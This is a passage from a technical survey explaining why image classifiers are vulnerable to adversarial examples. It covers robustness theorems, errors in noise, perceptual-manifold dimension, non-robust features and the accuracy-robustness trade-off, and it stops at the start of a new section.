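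On this task, therefore, robustness can increase significantly only if the error rate falls. This limit doesn't explain why there are errors at all, since a perfect classifier only needs to check whether a point's distance from the centre is below 1.15. A simpler network that squares its inputs learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data. With a million training points, it again made no errors in 20 million tests, but its boundary was an ellipsoid with the wrong width in well over half of the 500 directions. These faults cancel out on a typical point, but an attacker can pick a point where they add up. When the researchers started the network from a perfect boundary, further training lowered its average loss and brought the adversarial examples back.

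*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another nearly perfect classifier for the spheres, which needs only a modest amount of data. It links any two points that are closer than a threshold. Random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and random points on the outer sphere are almost always about 1.84 apart. A threshold just above 1.41 therefore links the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points isolated.

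Gilmer and colleagues also checked whether error rates could explain why networks are vulnerable on MNIST digits. They constructed an imaginary set of errors containing 1% of the digits, at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. A model can therefore make about as many mistakes on MNIST as a real network and still be about five times more robust, so the error rate alone doesn't explain why the real network's errors are so close to the digits.

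### Theorems about every classifier

The result for the spheres needs a classifier that makes mistakes. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped this requirement by counting any change of the model's answer away from the original label. They considered images as points in a cube, with each of the n pixel values between 0 and 1, and made two assumptions:

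- The classifier assigns the class in question to at most half of the cube.
- The images of that class are spread out, so that their density nowhere exceeds a limit U. A class that fills the cube evenly has U = 1, and one that fills a thousandth of it evenly has U = 1,000.

The proof then takes three steps. All the points that the classifier assigns to other classes make up at least half of the cube. By an isoperimetric inequality, almost every point in the cube is within a short distance ε of this half. The few points that are further away are the only safe ones, and because the density is limited, only a small share of the class's images can be among them. A random image of the class is therefore misclassified already, or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with probability at least

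$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon} .$$

(This is the version that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, after correcting a slip in the published exponent.)

For a class that fills the cube evenly, a change of length 1 is enough for more than 99% of images. The cube for CIFAR-10 images has a diagonal of about 55, and a change of length 1 spread evenly over the 3,072 values moves each by less than 5 of its 255 steps. A similar theorem applies if the attacker can change a few values by any amount, and changing about 166 of the 3,072 values is then enough for nearly every image.

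The theorem is much weaker for the L-infinity norm, which most experiments use. For example, a classifier might look at a single pixel and answer "bright" or "dark". An attacker may have to move that pixel by half its range to change the answer. This change is tiny in Euclidean length compared with 55, but enormous as a limit on every pixel. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that a better proof would not remove this weakness.

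Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the assumption about density with one about how images arise. They assumed that a generator, such as a neural network that produces pictures, turns d random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution into an image. They also assumed that the generator is smooth, so a small change to the numbers makes only a small change to the image. If the image never changes by more than L times the change in the numbers, a perturbation of length 2L can change any classifier's answer on more than 80% of images, provided that no class contains more than half of them. A typical image has a length of about √d on the same scale, so the perturbation is relatively small when d is large.

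Their analysis also offers an explanation of transfer. If two classifiers rarely disagree on ordinary images, then for most images a single small perturbation exists that changes both classifiers' answers. Szegedy and colleagues observed on MNIST that perturbations made against one classifier also misled another, but the analysis does not establish that this will happen.

Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with real networks, using a generator with d = 100. For CIFAR-10, the theorem guarantees that a quarter of images have an adversarial example within 10% of an average image's length. The attacks needed changes of only about 0.02% of that length against ordinary networks, and 0.2% against an adversarially trained network. The limit therefore allows networks about 500 times more robust than the ordinary ones and 50 times more robust than the adversarially trained one. Fawzi and colleagues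 suspected that their limit was too generous because their measure of smoothness was conservative.

Another of their results shows that part of the gap is avoidable. Any classifier can be modified to first replace its input with the nearest image that the generator can produce. An attacker who may make any change to the modified classifier's input then needs a perturbation at least half as long as the one needed by an attacker who must stay among generated images. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the unrestricted perturbations were 20 to 30 times shorter than the restricted ones.

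### Errors in random noise

The theorems need a precise description of the data, which nobody has for photographs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, avoided the problem by studying a distribution that they could describe exactly: one photograph plus random noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ per pixel value, and the network misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies. If the decision boundary is flat, its distance from the clean photograph is

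$$d=\sigma z_\mu ,$$

with z as before. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23, whatever the number of dimensions. The length of the noise itself does depend on the dimensions, because it is about σ√n. In three dimensions it is 0.17, but for a CIFAR-10 image it is 5.54. A network that fails on 1% of these noisy images must therefore have an error more than twenty times closer than the noisy images are.

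A single flat boundary at an unremarkable distance from an image can explain much of why networks tolerate random noise so much better than adversarial perturbations. To test this on real boundaries, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each of several networks misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of a test image. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. In one example, a network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. The noise had a length of about 31. The formula predicted a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.

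Ford and colleagues applied an isoperimetric inequality to images that already contain noise. It guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies of an image are within σz of an error, whatever the shape of the network's decision boundary. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and z increases as the error rate in noise falls. The five models they tested were all close to this limit. Adversarial training had moved the errors further away, mainly by lowering the error rate in noise, as the theorem requires. Training on noisy images also brought some adversarial robustness. Several published defences that relied on gradient masking did no better in noise than an undefended network.

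For clean photographs, the relation is only an observation, and it has an exception. An adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues became more robust to small perturbations without improving in noise, because its boundary is far from flat. The word "consequence" in the paper's title is also too strong here. A boundary at a given distance produces both kinds of error, so the noise errors don't explain why the boundary is close, and that still needs an explanation. Training on noise doesn't easily remove the noise errors. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained at σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images, but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

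### Classes that fill very little of the space

The inevitability theorems guarantee nothing when U is too large, and small restrictions on the images can make it too large. If every value of a CIFAR-10 image moves by the usual budget of 8/255, the change has a Euclidean length of 1.74. At that length, Shafahi and colleagues' theorem gives no guarantee once a class fills less than about 1/146,000 of the cube. Restricting 18 of the 3,072 pixel values to half their range is enough to make a class that small. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, which is a far tighter restriction.

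Shafahi and colleagues recognized this possibility themselves. They enlarged MNIST digits, as Tanay and Griffin had, and proved that the best possible robustness per pixel stays the same at every size. The enlarged digits have more dimensions but fill a smaller share of the cube, and the two effects cancel exactly. They then compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of values. Networks were much easier to mislead on CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that the variety of the images matters more than the dimension. They also called the question in their title "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

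Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) turned this exception into a general result in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. One seems to exist for natural images, since people recognize them despite small perturbations. An image is robustly classified only if it lies deeper than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, very little of a region's volume is that deep. For example, removing a layer 0.1 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of its volume. A robust classifier can therefore exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in an exponentially small part of the space.

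Small volume is not enough to ensure that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could share the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore added the condition that the regions lie more than 2ε apart, except for a small overlap. A robust classifier then exists, which assigns each class its own region plus a margin of ε around it. One of their examples puts one class in a small cap on a sphere, with its density rising without limit towards the centre of the cap, and spreads the other class evenly over the rest. In this case, Shafahi and colleagues' formula does not guarantee adversarial examples, and a flat cut through the sphere is a robust classifier.

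This result doesn't contradict the inevitability theorems, which assume that the data are spread out. It also doesn't show how to find the robust classifier from training data, except in special cases such as classes that lie near separate flat subspaces. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) draws a similar distinction for attacks, between whether errors lie near the data and whether a particular attack can reach them. The theorems in this section concern only whether robust classifiers or nearby errors exist.

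Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much of the cube real classes fill, using photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and pictures that a classifier had to sort by which of ten image generators made them. For each class, they drew the smallest box around the images, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. At 32 × 32 pixels, the box around an average class of seeds filled about e⁻²⁴⁵⁸ of a unit cube, a fraction with more than a thousand zeros after the decimal point. At higher resolutions, the volume of the boxes shrank even faster than the increase in dimensions would suggest.

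These volumes are uncertain because the researchers had only a few hundred original images for many classes and added rotated, cropped and filtered copies. A box around copies of 300 photographs may be much smaller than a box around every possible photograph of that seed. But the theorem stops working below a volume of around 1/146,000, and the classes would still be too small for it even if the estimates were far too low. The researchers couldn't measure whether the classes are also well separated, so they did not show that a robust classifier exists for these images.

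Higher resolution made real networks more fragile, which should not have happened if dimension mattered only through these theorems. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, one for each combination of four designs, four kinds of training or defence, three datasets and four image sizes. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value needed to make it misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 for the food images and more than 20 for the generated ones.

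Because the figure is a squared quantity, the typical change to each pixel fell by a smaller factor, between about 2.4 and 4.8. The larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the total Euclidean length of the perturbation rose, but by much less than the factor of 6.25 that comes from enlarging an image and its perturbation together. These networks therefore became more fragile per pixel as the resolution grew, which Shafahi and colleagues' result for enlarged digits does not predict. The larger images contain finer detail, and networks may respond to it in ways that an attacker can exploit. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the data's geometry or the networks' design.

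They also proved that, in high dimensions, an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer needs a change only a little larger than one who will accept any wrong answer. If the classifier assigns at least a thousandth of the cube to the target class, the change has to be longer by about 1.5, however many dimensions there are. This proof again assumes that the data are spread out. In their experiments, targeted attacks needed larger changes than untargeted ones, but the absolute difference shrank as the resolution rose.

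### Perceptual manifolds

The theorems about the data leave open the possibility that the images of a class fill almost none of the input space, while the region that a network assigns to the class fills much of it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this mismatch is the origin of adversarial examples. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. The perceptual manifold for "cat" includes any input that scores above 0.9, whether or not it looks like a cat.

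To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then run a gradient-based targeted attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation, and stop as soon as the probability of the chosen class passes 0.9. They repeat this from many random starts and estimate the dimension of the resulting collection of images in two ways.

The main estimate is the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ of the samples along D perpendicular directions, where D is the number of pixel values:

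$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and D if they vary equally in all directions. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In high dimensions, these distances are almost equal. This method underestimates the dimension unless the number of samples is enormous, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results for networks as lower bounds.

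The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on normal images and 0% robust accuracy, and about 10 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment" because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. There are therefore exponentially many images that the network confidently labels "cat" and a person would not.

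The gap was similar in larger networks. For an ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, the ratio was above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and practically the same for a string of random letters.

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the network's class region with an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions. They placed its centre at random in the cube and calculated the average squared distance from a random point x:

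$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{distance}^2\big]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac d6}-R\Big\}^2 .$$

R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The formula follows because the squared difference between two random values from 0 to 1 averages 1/6. In each of the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no width, the full 1/6 counts toward the squared distance. Across the other d directions combined, the distance to the centre is about √(d/6), and the ellipsoid covers R of that distance. Salvatore and colleagues report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those that extend in every direction.

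The model shows how a larger region can come closer to every image, but dimension has this effect only if the radii are large too. If R is close to zero, the two terms add up to D/6, whatever the dimension. The model also falls well short of explaining why adversarial perturbations are so small. A squared distance of 50 means a length of about 7, whereas the largest perturbation within the usual budget has a length of 1.74.

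The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness, most from a public leaderboard of defences. Networks with higher robust accuracy tended to have a lower dimension. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still 25 times the figure for photographs. Their class regions were also further from random noise, with squared distances of up to about 600, compared with almost zero for the standard network. In the few classes with the lowest dimensions, some samples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, but nearly all the others looked like noise.

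This correlation doesn't establish that high dimension causes the fragility. Salvatore and colleagues count the pattern in favour of their prediction because it appeared even though none of the 18 networks was trained to have a lower dimension. But the robust networks differ from the standard one in other ways. Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the images, which could both raise the robust accuracy and lower the measured dimension. High dimension also doesn't rule out robustness. One network resisted attacks on 43.21% of test images, although its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 across the classes.

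The sampling method raises a further difficulty because each sample starts as random noise, which already varies equally in all 3,072 directions. A standard network needs only a tiny change to pass the 0.9 threshold, so each sample stays almost identical to its starting noise, and the collection has nearly the same dimension as the noise. One would expect a participation ratio of 3,060 from any network that is so easy to push into a confident answer. For these networks, the dimension is then largely another measure of how close the class region is to random noise, so a correlation between the two is hardly surprising. The near-identical results for bedrooms and random letters fit this reading.

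A strict definition of dimension wouldn't distinguish robust networks from others. A small enough change to any image in the set leaves its probability above 0.9, so the set has all 3,072 dimensions for every network. The comparison with people also has a problem, because the figure of 10 comes from photographs in a dataset. Nobody has sampled the images that people would accept as cats in the way that Salvatore and colleagues sampled the images that a network accepts.

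They tested whether noise is a reasonable starting point for measuring distances. When they started from photographs of other classes instead, the distance to the "truck" region was slightly shorter, and the networks ranked in much the same order. This supports the finding that the class regions of fragile networks lie close to everything, including photographs. To show that dimension is the cause, researchers would have to lower it without adversarial training and find that robust accuracy rises as a result.

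## The explanation from predictive patterns that people do not use

The geometric explanations do not explain what a network responds to when a small perturbation changes its answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that it responds to patterns that do predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier uses any predictive pattern, whether or not people notice it. Ears and whiskers predict "cat", but a faint texture may predict it just as well, and training does not favour one over the other. If a small perturbation replaces that texture with one typical of dogs, the network's answer changes, although a person still sees a cat.

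They defined such patterns for problems with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho\;>\;0 .$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst change that the budget allows:

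$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma\;>\;0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a perturbation within the allowed budget can make it stop doing so. Whether a feature counts as robust therefore depends on the budget and on the norm used to measure the perturbation. People choose both to match the changes they overlook, which is why Ilyas and colleagues called adversarial examples a human phenomenon.

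### A training set filtered through a robust network

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, then removing them from the training images should produce a robust network even with ordinary training. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, which is equivalent to moving every colour value by about 2 of its 255 steps.
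2. For each training image, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image by gradient descent, with no limit on the size of the change, until the robust network's second-to-last layer responds to it almost as it does to the original image.
4. Give the result the original image's label.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

Only a linear step follows the second-to-last layer, so that layer holds everything the robust network uses to choose a class. Anything else in the new image comes from the random starting image and has no systematic relation to the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

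| Training method and images | Accuracy on normal test images | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, filtered through the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, filtered through an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

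The new network resisted attacks within the smaller budget on almost half of the test images, although it had never trained on an adversarial example. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps reduced this figure by no more than two percentage points. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the filtered images were not just an encoding of the first network's parameters.

In later tests, this robustness held only against small perturbations. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used AutoAttack and measured 18.9% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, close to the original figure, and 12.4% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured 42.2% at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. A budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with more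 than three times the Euclidean length of any that Ilyas and colleagues tested.

Li and colleagues concluded from the low figures that features in the data cannot be the only source of the vulnerability. Crawford and colleagues offer another explanation for these figures. At 8/255, most of the successful adversarial examples against the new network also changed the outputs of separately trained copies, which suggests that the networks all used the same fragile features. When they used the new network as the filter for another round, the resulting images looked much more like those from an ordinary network than those from a robust one. The new network had apparently learned non-robust features through ordinary training on images that were supposed to lack them. The filtering experiment therefore shows that changing the training images alone can make a network more robust, but not that the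 filter removes all the non-robust features.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues' other experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough to classify normal images:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Use PGD to add a perturbation, with a length of at most 0.5, that makes the network assign the image to the target class.
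4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on normal images with their correct labels.

In the random version, they drew each target from all ten classes. In the fixed version, they gave each class the label of the next one on the list, so every bird was labeled "cat" and every deer "dog". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, fish and insects.

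| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with normal images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random, with perturbed images | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed, with perturbed images | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% and 11% accuracy. The two CIFAR-10 networks also reached 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of test images, so the result did not depend on a single test set.

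The result is surprising because every label in the fixed version looks wrong to a person. Someone who learned from these pictures would call birds "cats" and get every test image wrong. Every training image labelled "cat" was a bird with a faint perturbation, yet the new network recognised many cats in unperturbed test images. The perturbations towards "cat" must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs of cats. If they had exploited only accidental faults in the first network, the new one would have learned nothing from them about normal photographs. This is evidence against overfitting as a complete explanation.

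With random relabelling, an image's visible content doesn't predict its label, but with fixed relabelling it predicts the wrong one. A network can then fit the whole training set by learning to call birds "cats", a rule that fails on the test set. To see which rule the network had learned, Ilyas and colleagues also scored its test answers against the shifted labels. Only 16.2% matched the shifted labels, while 43.7% matched the true ones. They then made the perturbations against an adversarially trained network, which should leave few non-robust features to learn from. A network trained on the resulting images gave the shifted label on 65.5% of the test images and the true label on 5.8%.

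Other researchers have reproduced the effect. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collected six comments for the online journal Distill. It reported no failed replications, even though two of the commenters who reran the experiment had started out sceptical. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones.

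The finding that networks favor hidden patterns over visible ones is less dependable. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) repeated the fixed version with L2 perturbations, and the network gave the true label for 33.2% of test images and the shifted label for 27.3%. With L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, it gave the true label for 23.7% and the shifted label for 40.4%. In this second case, the network still learned something from the perturbations but relied more on the patterns people can see.

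Non-robust features would also explain transfer. If the patterns are in the data, networks trained on different samples should find similar ones, as did the two MNIST networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on separate halves of the data. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-label images made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often misled the designs that learned most from these images.

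### Two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud. The clouds have the same shape and are centred at μ and −μ. Write vᵢ for the variance along direction i. The most accurate classifier answers with the sign of

$$\sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{v_i}\,x_i .$$

The weight on a direction is therefore large wherever the variance is small, if the class centres differ along it at all. Suppose the classes differ along two directions, one broad and one narrow. Along the broad direction, the centres are at ±1 and the standard deviation is 1. Along the narrow one, the centres are at ±0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The broad direction alone gives 84% accuracy and the narrow one 98%. The best classifier combines them with weights of 1 and 40 and reaches 98.7%. Moving each image 0.2 towards the other class along the narrow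 direction, which is the distance between the centres, reduces the classifier's accuracy to about 9%.

The vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker's budget counts a change of 0.2 the same in every direction. The classifier in effect counts standard deviations, so 0.2 is a small change along the broad direction and a very large one along the narrow direction. To quantify the mismatch, Ilyas and colleagues replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on large perturbations, whose strength is C. The attack then adds to the model's loss

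$$\sum_i\left[\left(\frac{C v_i}{C v_i-1}\right)^2-1\right],$$

which rises steeply as any variance falls towards 1/C. For a given total variance, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, so that the two measures agree up to a constant factor.

Adversarial training changes the classifier's measure. It leaves the estimated centres alone but replaces each variance with

$$\frac{v_i}{2}+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac{v_i}{\lambda}+\frac{v_i^2}{4}} ,$$

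where 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. A narrow direction now counts as having a variance of at least 1/λ. If 1/λ is 0.1, the weights in the example change from 1 and 40 to about 0.84 and 0.85. Accuracy under attack rises from 9% to 79%, and accuracy on normal data falls from 98.7% to 86%.

Tanay and Griffin attribute the boundary's tilt along directions in which the data vary little to overfitting. But in the Gaussian model, even a classifier computed from the true distribution of the data puts a large weight on these directions, because they help to predict the label.

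### Objections to the inference

Several of the Distill commenters accepted the results but questioned what they prove. Ilyas's team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

One doubt was that the new network might have learned from faint traces of robust features. With random labels, an image's visible content starts out unrelated to its label, but a perturbation towards "frog" may make the image slightly greener, which would be enough to create a correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated the effect with ten linear features whose robustness he could prove. A classifier that used only these features reached 23.5% on the normal test set after training on the random-label images, so visible patterns account for part of the 63.3%. With fixed labels, the same classifier reached 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom and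 colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed version to rule out such leakage, since a small perturbation cannot reverse a robust feature that already points to the wrong label. The fixed-label result is therefore the stronger evidence, although its accuracy is lower.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the new network was copying the old one, which is called distillation. He trained a network briefly, until it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test set, and collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong. He left the images unchanged but labelled them with the network's wrong answers. A new network trained only on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. He also used a network trained on handwritten digits to label photographs of clothing, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the labelled clothing recognised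 91% of real digits. Mislabelled images can therefore teach a network a task without any adversarial perturbation.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the new network copies features from the first network, and said that this was their own hypothesis. The new network can do well on normal images only if the copied features work on those images. The two experiments also used labels from different sources. Wallace's labels were the first network's own errors, which contain information about how that network classifies images. The labels in Engstrom and colleagues' experiment followed a rule fixed in advance, so information about the first network could reach the new one only through the perturbations.

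The formal definition drew a more damaging objection. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, studied linear features, f(x) = a·x divided by its standard deviation. If the budget is an L2 length, their usefulness under attack is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\;-\;\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\mathrm{sd}(a\cdot x)} .$$

He searched the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 for non-robust features that distinguish trucks from frogs. No single direction was both clearly useful and fragile, but the sum of many weak, fragile directions was. So was a mixture of one robust, useful feature and one fragile, useless feature. The mixture meets the definition of a non-robust feature even though its only predictive part is robust. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features by that definition.

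Engstrom and colleagues conceded that the field needs a better definition but argued that their experiment excludes such mixtures. An attack on a mixture would reverse only its useless part. With fixed labels, the predictive part would then point to the wrong class, and the new network would fail on normal images, but it did not. The experiment therefore supports a claim narrower than the definition, that some fragile patterns are predictive in themselves.

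Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, explain the fixed-label result without features. They suppose that the decision boundary lies very close to the thin sheet of natural images and bends around them in shallow dimples, passing below the cats and above the other class. An attack pushes each cat down through the boundary and each image of the other class up through it. The new network is trained only on the shifted images with their new labels. It fits a boundary to the shifted sheet and bends it back towards the original one, so it ends up with nearly the same dimples as the first network. Shamir and colleagues say that their account need not contradict the one based on features. Their account explains why the two boundaries would be alike, but it assumes that the first network's dimples are in the right places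 for new images, which non-robust features could explain.

In the discussion, Ilyas's team narrowed their claim to say that some adversarial examples use predictive features. Nakkiran had built others that do not. The team also did not claim that the data alone are responsible, since some features may be learnable only by certain kinds of network.

### Usefulness under other kinds of training

Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful to networks that learn without labels. They made filtered versions of CIFAR-10 and of Tiny-ImageNet, a set with 200 classes, using either a robust or an ordinary network as the filter. They trained networks on the filtered images with three self-supervised methods: matching differently altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and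 compared its accuracy with the accuracy the same method reached when trained on the original images.

On CIFAR-10, images filtered through the robust network gave at least 79% of the original accuracy under every training method, while images filtered through the ordinary network gave as little as 31%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the images with non-robust features gave 64.5% of the original accuracy under ordinary training with labels, but 14.1% under the noise-removal method. Adversarial examples transferred well between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not "real" features.

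The conclusion depends on what "real" means. An image filtered through an ordinary network still looks like the random image it started from, and that visible content has nothing to do with its label. A method that doesn't use labels is unlikely to pick out the faint predictive pattern instead of the visible content, so the pattern could still predict the label despite the method's low score. The results count against a stronger version of the theory, in which any capable learner would find the same non-robust features. They also mean that the theory explains transfer only between networks trained in similar ways.

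Other evidence of hidden but predictive patterns does not rely on adversarial perturbations. Another of the Distill comments described networks that learn to classify images from only their high-frequency components, which are the finest details. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed this as a further example of models learning from data that look meaningless to people.

### Accuracy against robustness

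If fragile patterns help a classifier, one that doesn't use them should be less accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had already proved this for an artificial problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of d other features is random noise with mean ηy and variance 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, any one of these noisy features predicts the label barely better than chance, but the sign of their average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

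An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 can shift the average of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. This reduces the accuracy of the classifier that uses the weak features from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature moves only from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses it alone stays 95% accurate under the attack.

No cleverer classifier avoids the choice. When the strong feature disagrees with the combined weak ones in normal data, the strong one is nearly always wrong, so a very accurate classifier has to follow the weak ones. An attacker can manufacture exactly this disagreement by reversing the weak features. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of r has a robust accuracy of at most

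$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,r .$$

For p = 95%, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data would not help, because the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy is a property of the problem.

On real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training could improve ordinary accuracy when they had few training images, especially on MNIST. With more images, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced accuracy. It also reduced accuracy in later experiments, by 4.4 percentage points in Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks and by 6.3 points (from 94.1% to 87.8%) in Crawford and colleagues' 2026 replication.

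*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that smaller perturbations were enough to mislead the more accurate ones. For one attack, the fitted curve gives an average L-infinity distance of 0.033 for a model with 70% accuracy and 0.016 for one with 80%. The curve reaches zero at about 86%, so it cannot hold much beyond the models it was fitted to. The paper suggests that greater sensitivity to detail helps a model tell similar dog breeds apart but also gives an attacker more to exploit.

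These measurements do not show that the trade-off is unavoidable for photographs. Ilyas and colleagues describe a problem in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training does not find it because a fragile feature also predicts the label. Adversarial training finds it without losing accuracy. In such a case, non-robust features cause the vulnerability but no trade-off. Shamir and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the difficulty of training. A robust network needs deeper dimples around its training images, so its boundary has to turn more sharply and may miss small groups of images.

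Recent theory has not settled how accuracy and robustness are related. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) still treats the trade-off between them as real and attributes it to shortcuts that hold only in the environment the training data came from. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) finds that the relation depends on the model. In its simple examples, if perturbations change more than half of a model's answers, raising the model's accuracy on unperturbed inputs lowers its accuracy on perturbed ones.

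Crawford and colleagues' work suggests that robust networks lose ordinary accuracy specifically because they give up fragile features. They studied sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. Earlier researchers had found that it gives some robustness to very small perturbations without reducing ordinary accuracy, and had supposed that it teaches networks more robust features. Crawford and colleagues measured how large a perturbation had to be to alter the features that separately trained copies of a network share. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 length was 0.38 both for ordinary networks and for those trained with this method, so the method had not made the features more robust. The average was 1.61 for adversarially trained networks.

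## The explanation from features that share dimensions inside the network

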